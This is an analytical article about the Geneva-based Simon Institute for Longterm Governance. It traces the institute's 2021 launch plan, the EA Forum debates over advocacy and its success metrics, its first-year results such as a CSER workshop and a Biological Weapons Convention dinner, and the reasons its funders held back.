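# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's reports to the Effective Altruism Forum

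## The institute and the plan it announced in 2021

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva, Switzerland. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 to help the United Nations and other multilateral bodies (organisations through which many states act together) deal with global catastrophic risks. These are risks of serious harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic. The institute narrowed its work to artificial intelligence governance in 2023, according to Digital Watch's profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the economist and political scientist who formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited mental capacity.

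Both founders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. They met in 2014 while studying international relations and started a local group, EA Geneva, the next year. Seifert left university in 2016 to build it up. Stauffer went on to complexity science, advised the European Commission's research centre on evidence-based policymaking, and by 2021 was working at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which helps academics inform policy debates.

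The institute starts from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some longtermists hold a stronger version, which Oxford's Global Priorities Institute described in its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are to influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. Longtermists therefore worry especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

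The EA Forum is the movement's public discussion site, where organisations post plans and reviews and readers vote and comment. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance announced its launch and its plan there on 29 March 2021. It reported on its progress on 7 April 2022 in *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One*, remarking that it had not posted on the Forum since its founding. The Forum's topic page for the institute lists those two posts and one outside evaluation, and the list of posts under Seifert's user name, konrad, shows no later one from the institute.

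### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps that should lead from its work to its goal. Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, wrote theirs from the top down. The goal is the long-term flourishing of civilisation. For that, humanity has to anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems resilient enough to come through them. Policymaking can bring this about, they argued, because governments and international organisations offer the most influential way for people to coordinate deliberately around values. But policymaking needs at least four improvements first:

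- Society's dominant narratives should include future generations and take a long view of human progress.
- Institutions should take the interests of future generations into account.
- Policy agendas should cover tail risks (improbable events with extreme consequences) and the ways these interact. The UN agenda for the years after 2030, for example, should include catastrophic risks other than climate change.
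- Decision-makers should draw more on ethics and scientific evidence, cope better with complex systems, uncertainty and urgency, and deal more productively with disagreement and groupthink.

The institute chose to work on decision-making, on the grounds that better decision-making builds the capacity to achieve the rest.

Starting there has some merit, since a diplomat with no interest in the year 2200 may still want help reasoning under uncertainty. But the choice also relies heavily on a step that the founders did not argue for. A delegation that reasons better will first of all pursue its own aims better, and those aims may have little to do with people born two centuries from now. Stauffer and Seifert partly addressed this by including "more anchored in ethics" in what they meant by better decisions, but they gave no evidence that training changes what policymakers care about.

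The institute divided its planned work into three areas. For policy support, it would develop training programmes to help policy networks make sense of tail risks and cope with information overload. These networks include everyone involved in making policy, such as elected officials, civil servants, academics, campaigners and lobbyists. For field-building, it would assemble a community in Geneva of international civil servants and researchers with longtermist views, who could share what they knew. For research, it would synthesise existing studies, build formal models of how policy changes, and test decision-making tools in real policy settings.

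Some of this was already under way in March 2021. The founders were preparing a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, for diplomats and officials who work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They had also planned a book on long-term governance, and Stauffer had asked Forum readers for input on a book proposal in July 2020. In the launch post, they said they would instead write a series of working papers, five on the institute's founding ideas and three on decision support, so that they could publish the material sooner and revise it more easily. A draft of the first paper, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, went online about a month later. Its central concept is "long-term institutional fit", which it divides into spatial, temporal, functional and representational dimensions.

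Stauffer and Seifert said their institute would help policymakers absorb information about catastrophic risks, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others already supplied. EA Funds' donation page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, likewise contrasts think tanks that supply information with one that helps policy networks process it. The most similar efforts were two British ones, a parliamentary group for future generations and a policy organisation then called Alpenglow, but both worked on national policy. The founders said that more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers had shaped the design, and that most of the policy actors they interviewed saw a need for support. This is weak evidence of demand, since interviewees lose nothing by agreeing that help would be welcome.

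### Geneva, the UN and a low profile

One argument for working with multilateral bodies is that reducing a global catastrophic risk benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so each country has reason to leave the effort to others. Many of the risks also arise between countries, as nuclear war does, or need a joint response, as pandemics do. Stauffer and Seifert also argued that this work was neglected. Existing longtermist policy groups worked on national policy in the United States or Britain, and marginally in the European Union, while hardly anyone in EA worked with the UN. They thought that national security concerns heavily constrained work at the national level, and that contacts in Geneva would give access to national governments anyway, because almost all of them are represented there.

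Geneva hosted the UN's operations and most other international organisations, and by the founders' count its policy events drew more visitors each year than the city had inhabitants (300,000). Local foundations held $17 billion, most of it tied to the area and, they wrote, almost impossible to access from elsewhere. The founders had also lived in Geneva since 2014 and knew people there. They might expand to Brussels later if the institute's work proved valuable.

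Stauffer and Seifert wanted to build organisational capacity first, and did not intend to run advocacy campaigns or to recommend policies in the foreseeable future. They argued that public attention can shift a political agenda but can easily backfire on an organisation too small to handle it. Getting a proposal adopted and implemented takes sustained effort at several levels of government. The rare moments when large changes become possible, which policy scholars call windows of opportunity, favour those with established networks. The institute would therefore start with small groups and personal contacts and earn a reputation, so that it would be in place when a window opened.

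They also meant this caution to reduce downside risk, the chance that well-meant policy work does harm, for example by discrediting an idea. They planned to embed their training in other organizations' projects, including those of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, the UN's training institute and the Swiss mission.

The founders chose a name that openly signals longtermism because they wanted to help establish long-term governance as a field. They judged that concern for future generations already lay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable in politics, and cited the UN's sustainability agenda and the EU's foresight work as examples. They also expected an explicit name to help allies find them, remind them of their values and make it harder to drift into other projects. But they kept the effective altruism label off the institute to avoid reputational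 damage, politicisation and conflict with the movement's other activities.

This may not have created much distance from effective altruism. Until the institute had nonprofit status, donors gave through EA Geneva, which also handled the institute's career advice, and the founders listed benefits to the EA community among their main motives. The institute's website presented it as a longtermist organisation, but a diplomat who searched for the founders' names could have found these ties in a few minutes.

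### The money and the two-year test

Both founders had funding until the end of 2021. Stauffer and Seifert estimated their room for more funding that year, meaning the extra money they could use well, at between $113,000 and about $2 million. The smaller sum would pay for roughly one full-time position and let the institute continue as it was until the end of 2022. The larger sum would let them plan two years ahead for about seven full-time positions, and they hoped to hire up to five people in the first year for training, fundraising, operations and research.

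The top of that range is nearly eighteen times the bottom, and the institute would have been a quite different organisation at each end. A Forum user called Khorton asked the founders to add a note when they had published some writing, to help potential donors decide. Seifert posted links to papers and blog posts over the following three months, and on 1 July 2021 wrote that there was still "a lot of room for more funding".

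The founders gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to scale up and show first signs of impact. After at most a year and a half of work, they expected surveys and case studies to show five things:

- policymakers use insights and tools from the institute's training in their work;
- policymakers understand global catastrophic risks and longtermism better;
- longtermists understand international policymaking better;
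- individuals improve their career plans;
- the institute's research can pass academic peer review.

The governing board would then decide whether the institute had succeeded or failed. Whether it ever published a verdict belongs to the later history.

Unusually for a new organisation, the institute announced a date on which its board could declare it a failure. In the comment with the most votes, Aaron Gertler called the announcement "a model for how to write a 'new org' post" and praised the short timeline. He also found the metrics "a bit fuzzy in some cases" and asked what would happen if the board decided that the institute had missed its goals.

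Seifert accepted the point about fuzziness. He wrote that the institute had no baselines yet but would establish them through pilot projects by the end of September 2021, leaving a year to collect data. As for failure, he said the board had full power to decide whether the institute continued to exist. He quoted one of its members, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who saw the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The exact consequences would depend on the details of the board's conclusion.

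Baselines would help with part of the problem by making it possible to tell whether policymakers understand catastrophic risks better than they did a year earlier. But the founders set no threshold for any of the five signs, so it is unclear how much policymakers would have to improve, or how many of them. Peer review is the only sign that depends on a yes-or-no decision by outsiders with no stake in the institute, and it assesses research quality rather than influence on policy. The list also leaves out counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. A civil servant who uses a tool from a workshop, for example, might have picked up something similar elsewhere.

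The board's six members had strong credentials. They included Hertwig, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin; Catherine Rhodes, who ran CSER; and Nicolas Seidler, the director of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. Stauffer worked at the Interface, which was also helping to deliver the institute's training. Several of the people who would judge the institute were also its partners in some way, though this doesn't show that the board would have been lenient with the founders.

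### Michael Aird's questions about waiting

The longest discussion under the post was about the decision to build capacity before recommending anything. Michael Aird (MichaelA on the Forum), a longtermist researcher who had already commented on a draft, said he trusted the founders' judgement by default but gave several reasons why they might be wrong.

Aird thought the founders had written as if an organisation must either campaign in public or stick to building itself up. He said it could also research which policies to recommend, or privately press specific recommendations on a few key people, taking care to convey the ideas accurately. Private advocacy might work particularly well for cheap, technical measures that hardly anyone else follows. Aird's rough impression was that CSER, Alpenglow and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington were already advocating privately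 in this way.

Seifert answered that building capacity locally, as he meant it, included highly targeted advocacy. He assumed that a growing number of organisations would produce the policy analysis. He thought the hard part was turning a recommendation into policy, which depends heavily on context, and he cited missteps in the campaign over lethal autonomous weapons as a warning. When Aird asked whether the institute would advocate now or only later, Seifert said it was "all somewhat mixed up". For now, the institute would keep to the general message that the long-term future matters far more than policymakers allow for and that the world grossly neglects catastrophic threats. Its specific recommendations would concern only the decision-making process.

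The launch post's promise not to recommend policies is therefore narrower than it looks. The institute intended to persuade people from the start, but it held back advice on what a treaty or a budget should contain.

Aird next raised the possibility that an important window was about to close, or that the broad course of some policy area was being set at that moment. If so, it might be worth acting on a best guess even at a higher risk of backfire. Aird did not believe this himself, and he added that anyone tempted by it should first think about the unilateralist's curse, which is that when several people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

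Seifert sympathised with the urgency but thought acting on it was risky while longtermists had no fully worked-out policies to lobby for. He would rush only if such policies were ready, or if the institute was already working directly with the relevant policymakers. He thought that if an existential catastrophe was very close, the institute could do little beyond helping key actors coordinate, and that alarmism would lose it the credibility it had just begun to earn. He expected most of its impact to come 5 to 20 years later, with the reassessment of the UN's 2030 Agenda as one possible milestone.

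His premise about the missing designs has outside support. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, a review of a dozen groups, Nuño Sempere (2021) judged that the British parliamentary group for future generations had few longtermist proposals to bring forward, and that longtermists themselves were unsure which policies to push. But if ready designs are what's missing, that is also a reason to work on them, as Aird suggested. Seifert answered, in effect, that others would do so, but Sempere's finding suggests that not many had in 2021.

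Aird put the case in a friendlier way. Since nobody knows when the windows will open, longtermists as a group should spread their efforts between near and distant ones, and the Simon Institute could be among those preparing for the distant ones. Seifert agreed. He thought the institute should be able to take meaningful action directly within five years, but that a newcomer can't act urgently in a sustainable way because established players want to see it endure first. If he is right, the institute's slowness came more from being new than from strategy.

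Aird also asked whether anyone had compared the benefits and harms of past groups that began with public campaigns, with private advocacy and with capacity-building. Seifert pointed to the literature behind two of the forthcoming working papers. He reported that an advocacy campaign's budget does not correlate with its success, a finding he called well validated, especially in the United States. He said that an advocate's number of connections and knowledge of institutions do correlate with performance, and that a systematic review of advice to academics on policy engagement is consistent with this. He concluded that working from inside policy networks seemed more promising than pressing from outside, but said that this would benefit from more scrutiny.

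People with good connections may succeed because they join causes that were already going to win, or they may gain connections by winning. Findings from American lobbying also may not apply to the UN, where the institute planned to work. Aird had asked whether to build up first or advocate first, and a correlation between contacts and success does not settle that. He called the evidence a small update in favour of insider strategies, noting that he had not yet read the studies.

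Aird guessed that public pressure had opened a window of opportunity for action on climate change, since politicians know that some people now vote on the issue, and he also mentioned the civil rights movement. Seifert's view was that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that policymakers under pressure want to show that they are trying, so they choose whatever looks best at that moment. Pressure therefore helps once a good proposal is ready, but before that it may produce something bad that is hard to undo. He allowed that someone with only one chance might as well try a public campaign. His account of how politicians behave is plausible, but neither of them went through a historical case in enough detail to test it. The civil rights movement looks like a hard case for Seifert, since on Aird's reading the marches and protests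 helped to create the opportunity.

Another reason Seifert gave for avoiding public campaigns was that the institute dealt mostly with international civil servants, who have no voters to mobilise. Aird replied that Members of the European Parliament do have voters, and the founders had said they would draw on their connections in the EU as well as the UN. Even UN delegates take instructions from governments that answer to electorates, and Aird thought he had heard of voters changing their countries' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. He asked whether voters might matter after all, but nobody replied.

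### Sempere's case for two years of funding

The Simon Institute was three months old when Sempere reviewed it in June 2021, and he called that part of his review "brief and cursory". He did not assess its theory of change or its founders. He pointed out that his argument applies to any new longtermist organisation.

Sempere argued that success among new organisations probably has a long-tailed distribution, with most achieving little and a few achieving an enormous amount. Before anyone knows which kind an organisation is, its small chance of huge success raises its expected value well above what a typical one will achieve. As evidence comes in, the estimate usually drops sharply. Sempere guessed that about two years would be enough to tell whether an organisation deserved further investment. If so, funders should back many new organisations and then stop funding most of them. On that basis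 he estimated that funding the Simon Institute for its first two years and seeing how it fared "seems valuable", though he was not very certain. He also asked whether a grant to it would be a better use of money than the last dollar that Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder, spent on longtermist work, but he did not answer the question.

Sempere warned readers against basing real decisions on any of these evaluations, and reported that an earlier one of his contained significant errors about at least 3 of the 10 posts it covered. He also raised a more serious problem with the scheme itself. Silicon Valley can fund many start-ups and drop most of them because it has fairly reliable signs of progress, such as revenue and user growth, but longtermists would have to rely on much less certain ones. In the Simon Institute's case, a funder who waited the two years would have had the five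 signs from the launch post, with the baselines still to be measured and no pass mark for any of them.

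## What the first-year review reported

In April 2022 the Simon Institute reported that in its first year it had run 18 events with 504 attendees and published 14 texts. It had also built a database of 270 key contacts and accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance. Only Seifert worked there full time, and Stauffer spent at most 60% of a working week on it.

That is a lot for such a small organisation, but the figures measure only activity. Ten of the events were talks, five of them to effective altruism groups or research centres that already worked on existential risk or longtermism, and four to other academic audiences. Six of the texts were blog posts, including the launch announcement. The attendance total may count some people more than once, and the institute didn't report how many of its 270 contacts had worked with it.

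One online event, on complexity and information overload in decision-making, attracted 80 people, who rated it good or excellent. The institute organised it with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface and a UN research institute, and the speakers came from the European Commission, the World Health Organization and a British think tank. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure whether attendees used any of it at work.

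The founders tried to estimate their actual effects by asking what would have happened without their contribution. They called their answers educated guesses at best and promised a more systematic assessment later in 2022. Their main evidence came from two projects with established research groups.

### The workshop with CSER

Clarissa Rios Rojas, a researcher at CSER, asked the institute to help develop workshops for both researchers on global catastrophic risks and "policy brokers" from disarmament and disaster reduction. Policy brokers are people who carry knowledge into policymaking. CSER was trying to build a science-policy interface, a group in which researchers and policy people exchange knowledge and plan work together. The institute helped design and run a two-day online workshop in October 2021 with around 30 participants. Half were researchers, and half worked on risk management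 in international organisations.

According to the institute, Rios Rojas called its brainstorming, framing and facilitation instrumental in designing a productive group. Participants said the opportunities and insights had surprised them, and some wanted to move their careers towards neglected catastrophic risks. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, expressed interest in understanding these risks better. The institute selected this favourable testimony, and CSER's executive director sat on the institute's board.

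In its first-year review, the institute promised a joint report with CSER in 2022. *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023), CSER's account of the project, came out the following February with eleven authors, none from the institute. CSER's website summary of the project doesn't name the institute. But the report's Spanish version, *Construcción de una interfaz ciencia-política para abordar la Gobernanza Global*, credits the institute with co-designing and co-facilitating the first workshop and lists both founders among the group's 31 members.

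In a comment on the review, Nuño Sempere asked whether the workshops would have happened without the institute, which he had evaluated in 2021. CSER would almost certainly have held some version of them anyway, because it had the money and a plan for two workshops before its partnership with the institute began in July 2021. It had funding from the Templeton Foundation from March 2020 to February 2023, and between February and April 2021 it consulted 20 people from universities, governments and other organisations about what it could realistically achieve in "these two workshops".

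The institute thus made the workshop better, and the main evidence of how much is what Rios Rojas told the founders. In July 2022, CSER surveyed the group, asking members whether they understood catastrophic risks better and whether they had met or worked together outside the meetings. It did not ask about the institute's contribution separately from its own.

Sempere also called the two international bodies' stated interest "extremely non-committal", but it did lead to a joint report. UNDRR and the Science Council published *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) with CSER and the institute. The report examines hazards that could grow into global catastrophes and, according to UNDRR, draws on a literature review, an expert survey and consultations.

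The workshop probably wasn't solely responsible for it. CSER's consultation in early 2021 had already included a participant listed under both UNDRR and the Science Council. Ríos Rojas and colleagues noted that a research framework from the two bodies that year included the task of defining, assessing and managing existential risks. The workshop may have strengthened an existing interest.

### Dividing the credit for joint work

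Sempere's broader objection was that the institute had mostly worked in collaborations, which left him "really unsure" about both its counterfactual impact and its Shapley value. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint result among the people or organisations that produced it. Each partner's share is the average of what it adds on joining the project, taken over all the orders in which the partners could join one at a time.

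In an invented example, a workshop is worth 100 units if the institute and a partner run it together, and 60 if the partner runs it alone. The institute alone would produce nothing, perhaps because it has neither the experts nor the budget.

| Order of joining | Partner adds | Institute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Partner first, then institute | 60 | 40 |
| Institute first, then partner | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 80 | 20 |

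The institute's counterfactual impact is 40, because without it the workshop would be worth 60 instead of 100. The partner's is 100, because without the partner there would be no workshop. These add up to 140, so a donor who added up the claims in both organisations' reviews would overestimate what they achieved. The Shapley values, 80 for the partner and 20 for the institute, add up to 100.

A donor who knows that the partner will go ahead anyway, and only has to decide whether to support the institute, should use the counterfactual impact of 40. The Shapley value is more useful for comparing several organisations that contributed to the same results. But both figures depend on what the partner would have done alone. If the partner could have produced 95, the institute's counterfactual impact would fall to 5 and its Shapley value to 2.5. If the partner could have produced nothing, the two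 figures would rise to 100 and 50.

The institute gave no such estimate for the CSER workshop. When Sempere asked what percentage of the workshop's value came from the institute's participation, it thanked him for his critique but gave no number. Any number would have been rough, but donors could have learned from even a range whether the founders considered themselves essential to the workshop or a useful extra.

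### The dinner at the Biological Weapons Convention

The Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity group approached the Simon Institute about visiting the Biological Weapons Convention's meeting of states parties in Geneva. Because of COVID-19, the meeting took place almost a year late, from 22 to 25 November 2021, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Simon Institute gave the visitors practical information and organised lunches and dinners with diplomats and other researchers, most notably a dinner with senior figures from important national delegations and international organisations.

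The dinner cost between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time. A grantmaker in longtermist biosecurity said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That is roughly seven to eight times the cost.

At least one grantmaker in the field thought the dinner was worth far more than it cost. A dollar value is more informative than a good rating on a feedback form, because donors can compare it with what else they might buy. But the grantmaker didn't pay the $50,000, and people often name higher prices than they would pay. It is also one person's opinion of an event that the institute chose to highlight, so it is weak evidence of how valuable the other 17 were.

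The valuation also doesn't show that the dinner affected policy. Most of the benefits the institute described went to the researchers, who heard insider information and personal opinions and made contacts that had since proved useful to other longtermist projects. The institute also said it had successfully framed existential risks at the dinner, but it didn't name anything a delegation did differently afterwards.

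The founders thought that without them the researchers would have been less likely to get a look behind the scenes and unlikely to meet key people in a setting where they could speak openly. Sempere asked how much less likely. If the dinner was worth $50,000 and there was a 50% chance of an equally good one without the institute, the institute's expected contribution was $25,000, still about four times the cost. The dinner would only break even if that chance were 86% to 88%. The case for the dinner therefore holds even if the founders were quite wrong about what would have happened without them, and the $50,000 estimate is the weaker part of it.

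### Papers and career advice

The institute submitted three papers to academic journals in its first year. One was accepted, by *Complexity* in March 2022, after major revisions and more than ten months of review. *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha et al., 2022) surveys 41 works that apply ideas from complexity science to policymaking, and finds formal modelling in only 15 of them. It also presents its own simple simulation, a "coevolving network" in which policy actors and the connections between them change together.

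In the simulation, an actor's influence depended on its environment and on outside events that made dialogue and consensus easier. This fits the founders' view that an organisation should build up contacts and wait for a window of opportunity. But the simulated actors follow rules that the researchers wrote, so the result can't show that UN diplomacy works the same way. The founders said the paper wasn't meant to be directly useful to policymakers.

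The journal *Futures* rejected *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, the institute's first working paper, and *Government Information Quarterly* rejected a rapid review of the evidence on four strategies for strengthening policy decisions. The institute listed both rejections in the appendix, but the main text gave too rosy a picture. There, the institute wrote that the working paper had received "great interest and positive feedback", that the peer reviews of its central concept were highly encouraging, and that an academic version was on track.

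Journals rejected two papers in the first year, including the rapid review, which dealt most directly with how to improve decision-making, the founders' chosen focus. The paper that passed was more abstract. This matters more than the number of rejections, which isn't alarming because journals reject plenty of good papers.

The institute also cautiously claimed to have influenced careers. The founders held about 33 advice calls, many with people sent by 80,000 Hours and Effective Thesis, two EA-linked organisations that advise on careers and research topics. They gave three examples: someone decided to stay at a major French think tank, a young scholar chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics, and a research consultant decided to make their work more relevant to policy. The founders reasonably expected most of the value to show only after several years, so nobody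 could yet say whether these choices were better than the alternatives.

### How this compares with the five signs

After one year, Stauffer and Seifert had met the peer review test, one of their five signs of impact, with the *Complexity* paper. The three career decisions are weak evidence of better career plans.

The founders had more evidence on whether longtermists understood international policymaking better. Besides the Future of Humanity Institute's visit, they had discussed policy engagement with several CSER researchers in Cambridge and presented their work to more than 15 researchers at the Global Priorities Institute. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told them afterwards that she would help clarify concepts of existential risk for use in policy work. The founders thought the exchange had led to minor adjustments in the Global Priorities Institute's plans.

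The review gives the least evidence for the two signs that concern policymakers. It contains no example of an official using a tool from the institute's training. The Swiss government had started a research collaboration on international law and existential risk and was discussing the ideas in the working paper. The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had invited the institute to run its pandemic exercise. These invitations show that serious institutions were interested, an achievement for a newcomer, but they came before any measurable effect.

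The institute also did not report whether policymakers understood catastrophic risks better than before. Seifert had promised baselines by the end of September 2021, but the review contains none. The founders had interviewed 28 experts about obstacles to better risk management to prepare for training at the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's main yearly meeting on sustainable development. Those interviews might have served as a baseline, but the institute had not yet published an analysis of them. It did say that many policy actors understood risk distributions even less well than it had expected.

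After a year, the institute could show more influence on researchers who already shared its concerns than on the policymakers it had set out to help. Researchers were easier to reach, and they had come to the institute asking for help. The founders also had six months left before they expected to show all five signs. But the rest of their plan depended on influencing policymakers.

### Closed rooms and different vocabularies

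COVID-19 explains some of the gap. UN events in March and July 2021 moved online, and their shorter slots didn't suit the institute's intensive in-person formats. It had planned a two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk for the High-Level Political Forum, but instead contributed an online session on evidence-based decision-making. A two-day course on the UN for researchers in Oxford shrank to two hours online.

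The institute's only in-person public event was a talk on biological risks by CSER's Lalitha Sundaram, held alongside the Biological Weapons Convention's meeting of experts in late summer 2021. The convention's support staff welcomed it as a way to make the issue more visible. But few people came, because of COVID-19 restrictions and because the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, wasn't available.

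The pandemic exercise would be hard to run with busy diplomats even after COVID-19, because it takes three hours and many of them would need security clearance to take part. Sempere asked why they would need clearance, but got no answer. The institute concluded that it should run the exercise in diplomats' own vetted spaces instead of inviting them to outside events, and planned to start with national missions and training programmes in Geneva. It acknowledged that such spaces are more often national than international. This is in tension with the founders' hope of avoiding the security constraints on national policy work.

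The founders also found that they couldn't describe their work the same way to everyone. Different UN bodies talk about security, development, sustainability or human rights, and an outsider has to use each body's terms. Researchers found some descriptions not technical enough, while officials found others too theoretical. Talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to concentrate on progress. Proposed solutions often sounded to policy people like techno-utopianism, at odds with living within the planet's limits. Others asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much already happening looked dangerous.

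The institute could point to COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine as examples that these audiences recognised. It planned to test its messages in at least two studies, and it acknowledged that using different descriptions for different groups could cause confusion. That risk is real for an organisation whose main job is translating between researchers and officials, because if each group hears a version that suits it, they may leave a meeting believing they agree when they don't.

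Finally, the institute decided not to build up its own research staff. Research had been one of the three areas in the launch plan, but the founders had found that writing and revising papers took them longer than it would have with an editor and experienced researchers. They thought they were better placed to bring academics and policymakers together, and that doing more research would make them miss too many chances to do so. They would reconsider only if they unexpectedly received more than twice the donations they had said they could use and found a highly qualified research lead. In the meantime, they planned to write practical reference pieces and hoped someone else would take up their research questions.

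## The funding appeal and the dispute over the value of UN work

In its first year the Simon Institute received about CHF 144,000 ($156,000), near the bottom of the range its founders had given at launch. They had hoped to hire up to five people, but by April 2022 they had only one contractor, who had started in March.

The individual grants and donations the founders listed add up to more than this total. EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them to EA projects, gave $46,000. The founders had also signed agreements for CHF 50,000 from the Swiss government for a project on existential risk led by their board member Igor Linkov, and for CHF 30,000 through the Geneva Science-Policy Interface for the pandemic exercise. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. At the founders' own exchange rate, this comes to about CHF 190,000, a third more than they reported receiving, and they did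 not explain the difference. The Swiss government may have signed its grant but not yet paid it. This is only an inference from the other amounts, which come to about CHF 140,000, or exactly CHF 144,000 if the $46,000 was counted as francs.

### Why the funders held back

The founders had asked EA Funds for far more, about $600,000 across six proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports longtermist projects, turned down an application for network-building without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, investigated the institute and found it promising, but wanted a longer track record before recommending it.

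According to the founders, the main worry was downside risk, because they had ambitious, public-facing plans and little history of careful policy work. The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, therefore decided to pay for a minimal version of the institute and reassess after March 2022, when there would be more to evaluate.

Applying as an organisation made it even harder to get funding. The founders thought they needed an institution's credibility to work with the UN, but funders found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals and had no time to vet everyone involved. Funders also feared that an organisation would be harder to shut down if it failed. Seifert had stressed at the launch that the board could close the institute, but this evidently didn't resolve their concern.

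After months of talks, the founders accepted a condition not to pursue other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. From September 2021 they gave fundraising a low priority. The condition makes some sense given the unilateralist's curse, which Michael Aird had raised under the launch post, because a more optimistic funder could otherwise have paid for the full expansion. But the limit also made the founders slower to gather the evidence that the funders wanted.

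None of the EA Infrastructure Fund's reports on its 2021 grants lists one to the institute, so the founders' account of the fund's reasoning is hard to check. The fund did explain its thinking about a similar applicant, the Effective Institutions Project, which had asked for $70,000 to work on institutional decision-making and received $20,417. Max Daniel, a fund manager, wrote in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that early work in a new field has to meet an especially high standard. He argued that such work can attract a lot of people and money that then go to waste or do harm, and that even moderately successful efforts can crowd out better ones.

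Daniel also believed that in many cases nobody had a well-considered answer to whether improving a particular institution's decisions would do good overall. He asked, for instance, whether less bureaucracy at the UN Development Programme would help or hurt global health over the next decade. He worried most about general-purpose decision tools, because they mainly make an institution better at reaching the goals it already has. The Simon Institute's launch plan focused on decision-making, so it is open to the same objection.

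The EA Infrastructure Fund accepted 71% of the applications it evaluated between May and August 2021, according to Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *May-August 2021*, who also wrote that work on improving institutions needed stronger strategic foundations before it could use large sums well. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *September-December 2021*, put the rate for the following months at 78.5%. These rates count applications, many of them small, so they aren't directly comparable with the eight cents on the dollar that the Simon Institute received. But in spring 2021 the fund also gave $100,000 to Alpenglow, by then renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which already had contacts among British policymakers, so it was willing to pay for longtermist policy work, at least by a group with a stronger record.

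In the first-year review, the founders replied that their work was unlikely to cause harm. They reported that longtermists with experience of international policy did not find it particularly risky, and that the people who worried more knew the UN less well. They still thought a badly framed event might confuse an important concept, put off allies or steer them towards low-value work. The institute might also take up so much of the field that others stayed out of policy work that longtermists badly needed. As a safeguard, the founders worked with subject experts and made no policy recommendations of their own.

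People who know the UN are better placed to judge whether a dinner with diplomats could backfire. But they may think well of such work because they do it themselves, and the founders didn't name them or say how many they had asked. The reply deals mostly with confusion and embarrassment, whereas Daniel's worry would apply even to a training programme that went well, if it made officials better at pursuing the wrong goals.

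The founders added that their lack of money was a risk, because it left them unable to adapt quickly or manage a crisis. This is at least consistent with what Stauffer and Seifert had said at the launch about the dangers of public attention. More staff would probably make a given event safer. But the founders wanted the money mainly to do more, and a larger programme creates more chances for mistakes, so a funder could not assume that a bigger grant would lower the total risk.

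### The plan for Our Common Agenda

By the time of the review, the founders had a specific use for larger grants. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had published *Our Common Agenda*, a report of proposals for international cooperation. It introduced two concepts that longtermists cared about: existential risk and the intergenerational global public good, which is something that benefits people in every country and in later generations. The philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute had helped get both into the report through personal contacts in Guterres's office. The founders counted 17 of its 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals.

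At the launch, Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to be years away. A year later, the founders saw a rare window of opportunity already open, and the Secretary-General's office had asked them to contribute. They had expected to spend a lot of effort approaching the organisations involved, and were pleasantly surprised when the organisations approached them first. Others had created the opportunity, but the institute had planned at its launch to have contacts in place when one arose, and that part of the plan had worked.

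The founders expected the agenda to reach national policy by several routes. Governments negotiating over it might agree on global priorities that influenced their domestic policies, and they might update old treaties or write new ones. Longtermist groups in national capitals could cite the UN text when talking to their own governments. The agenda might also become the basis for revising the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's shared targets for 2030. In the process, the institute would learn which officials and governments were allies.

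The UN had scheduled a Summit of the Future for September 2023, and the institute planned to work on the agenda at least until then. It planned to write a briefing on existential risk for the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a panel preparing an independent report, and to advise on how to take account of people living after 2100. It would also contribute research to the UN's first Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and build an alliance of supportive states. The institute planned to bring Ord and others to Geneva, hold private dinners for senior officials, and gather the main longtermist policy groups for a retreat in January 2023. After the summit, it would publish an evaluation of its work.

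The alliance of states is probably the most important item on this list, because a briefing on existential risk changes little unless some governments argue for it. The founders barely explained the alliance. They named no government that might join and did not say what its members would ask for.

### What the money would buy

The founders described three levels of funding. About CHF 600,000 ($650,000) would let Seifert and Stauffer work full time for two years. About CHF 4 million ($4.3 million), their main scenario, would pay for a team working on Our Common Agenda until 2025. With about CHF 8 million ($8.6 million), they could also hire experts to build separate teams for biosecurity and AI governance.

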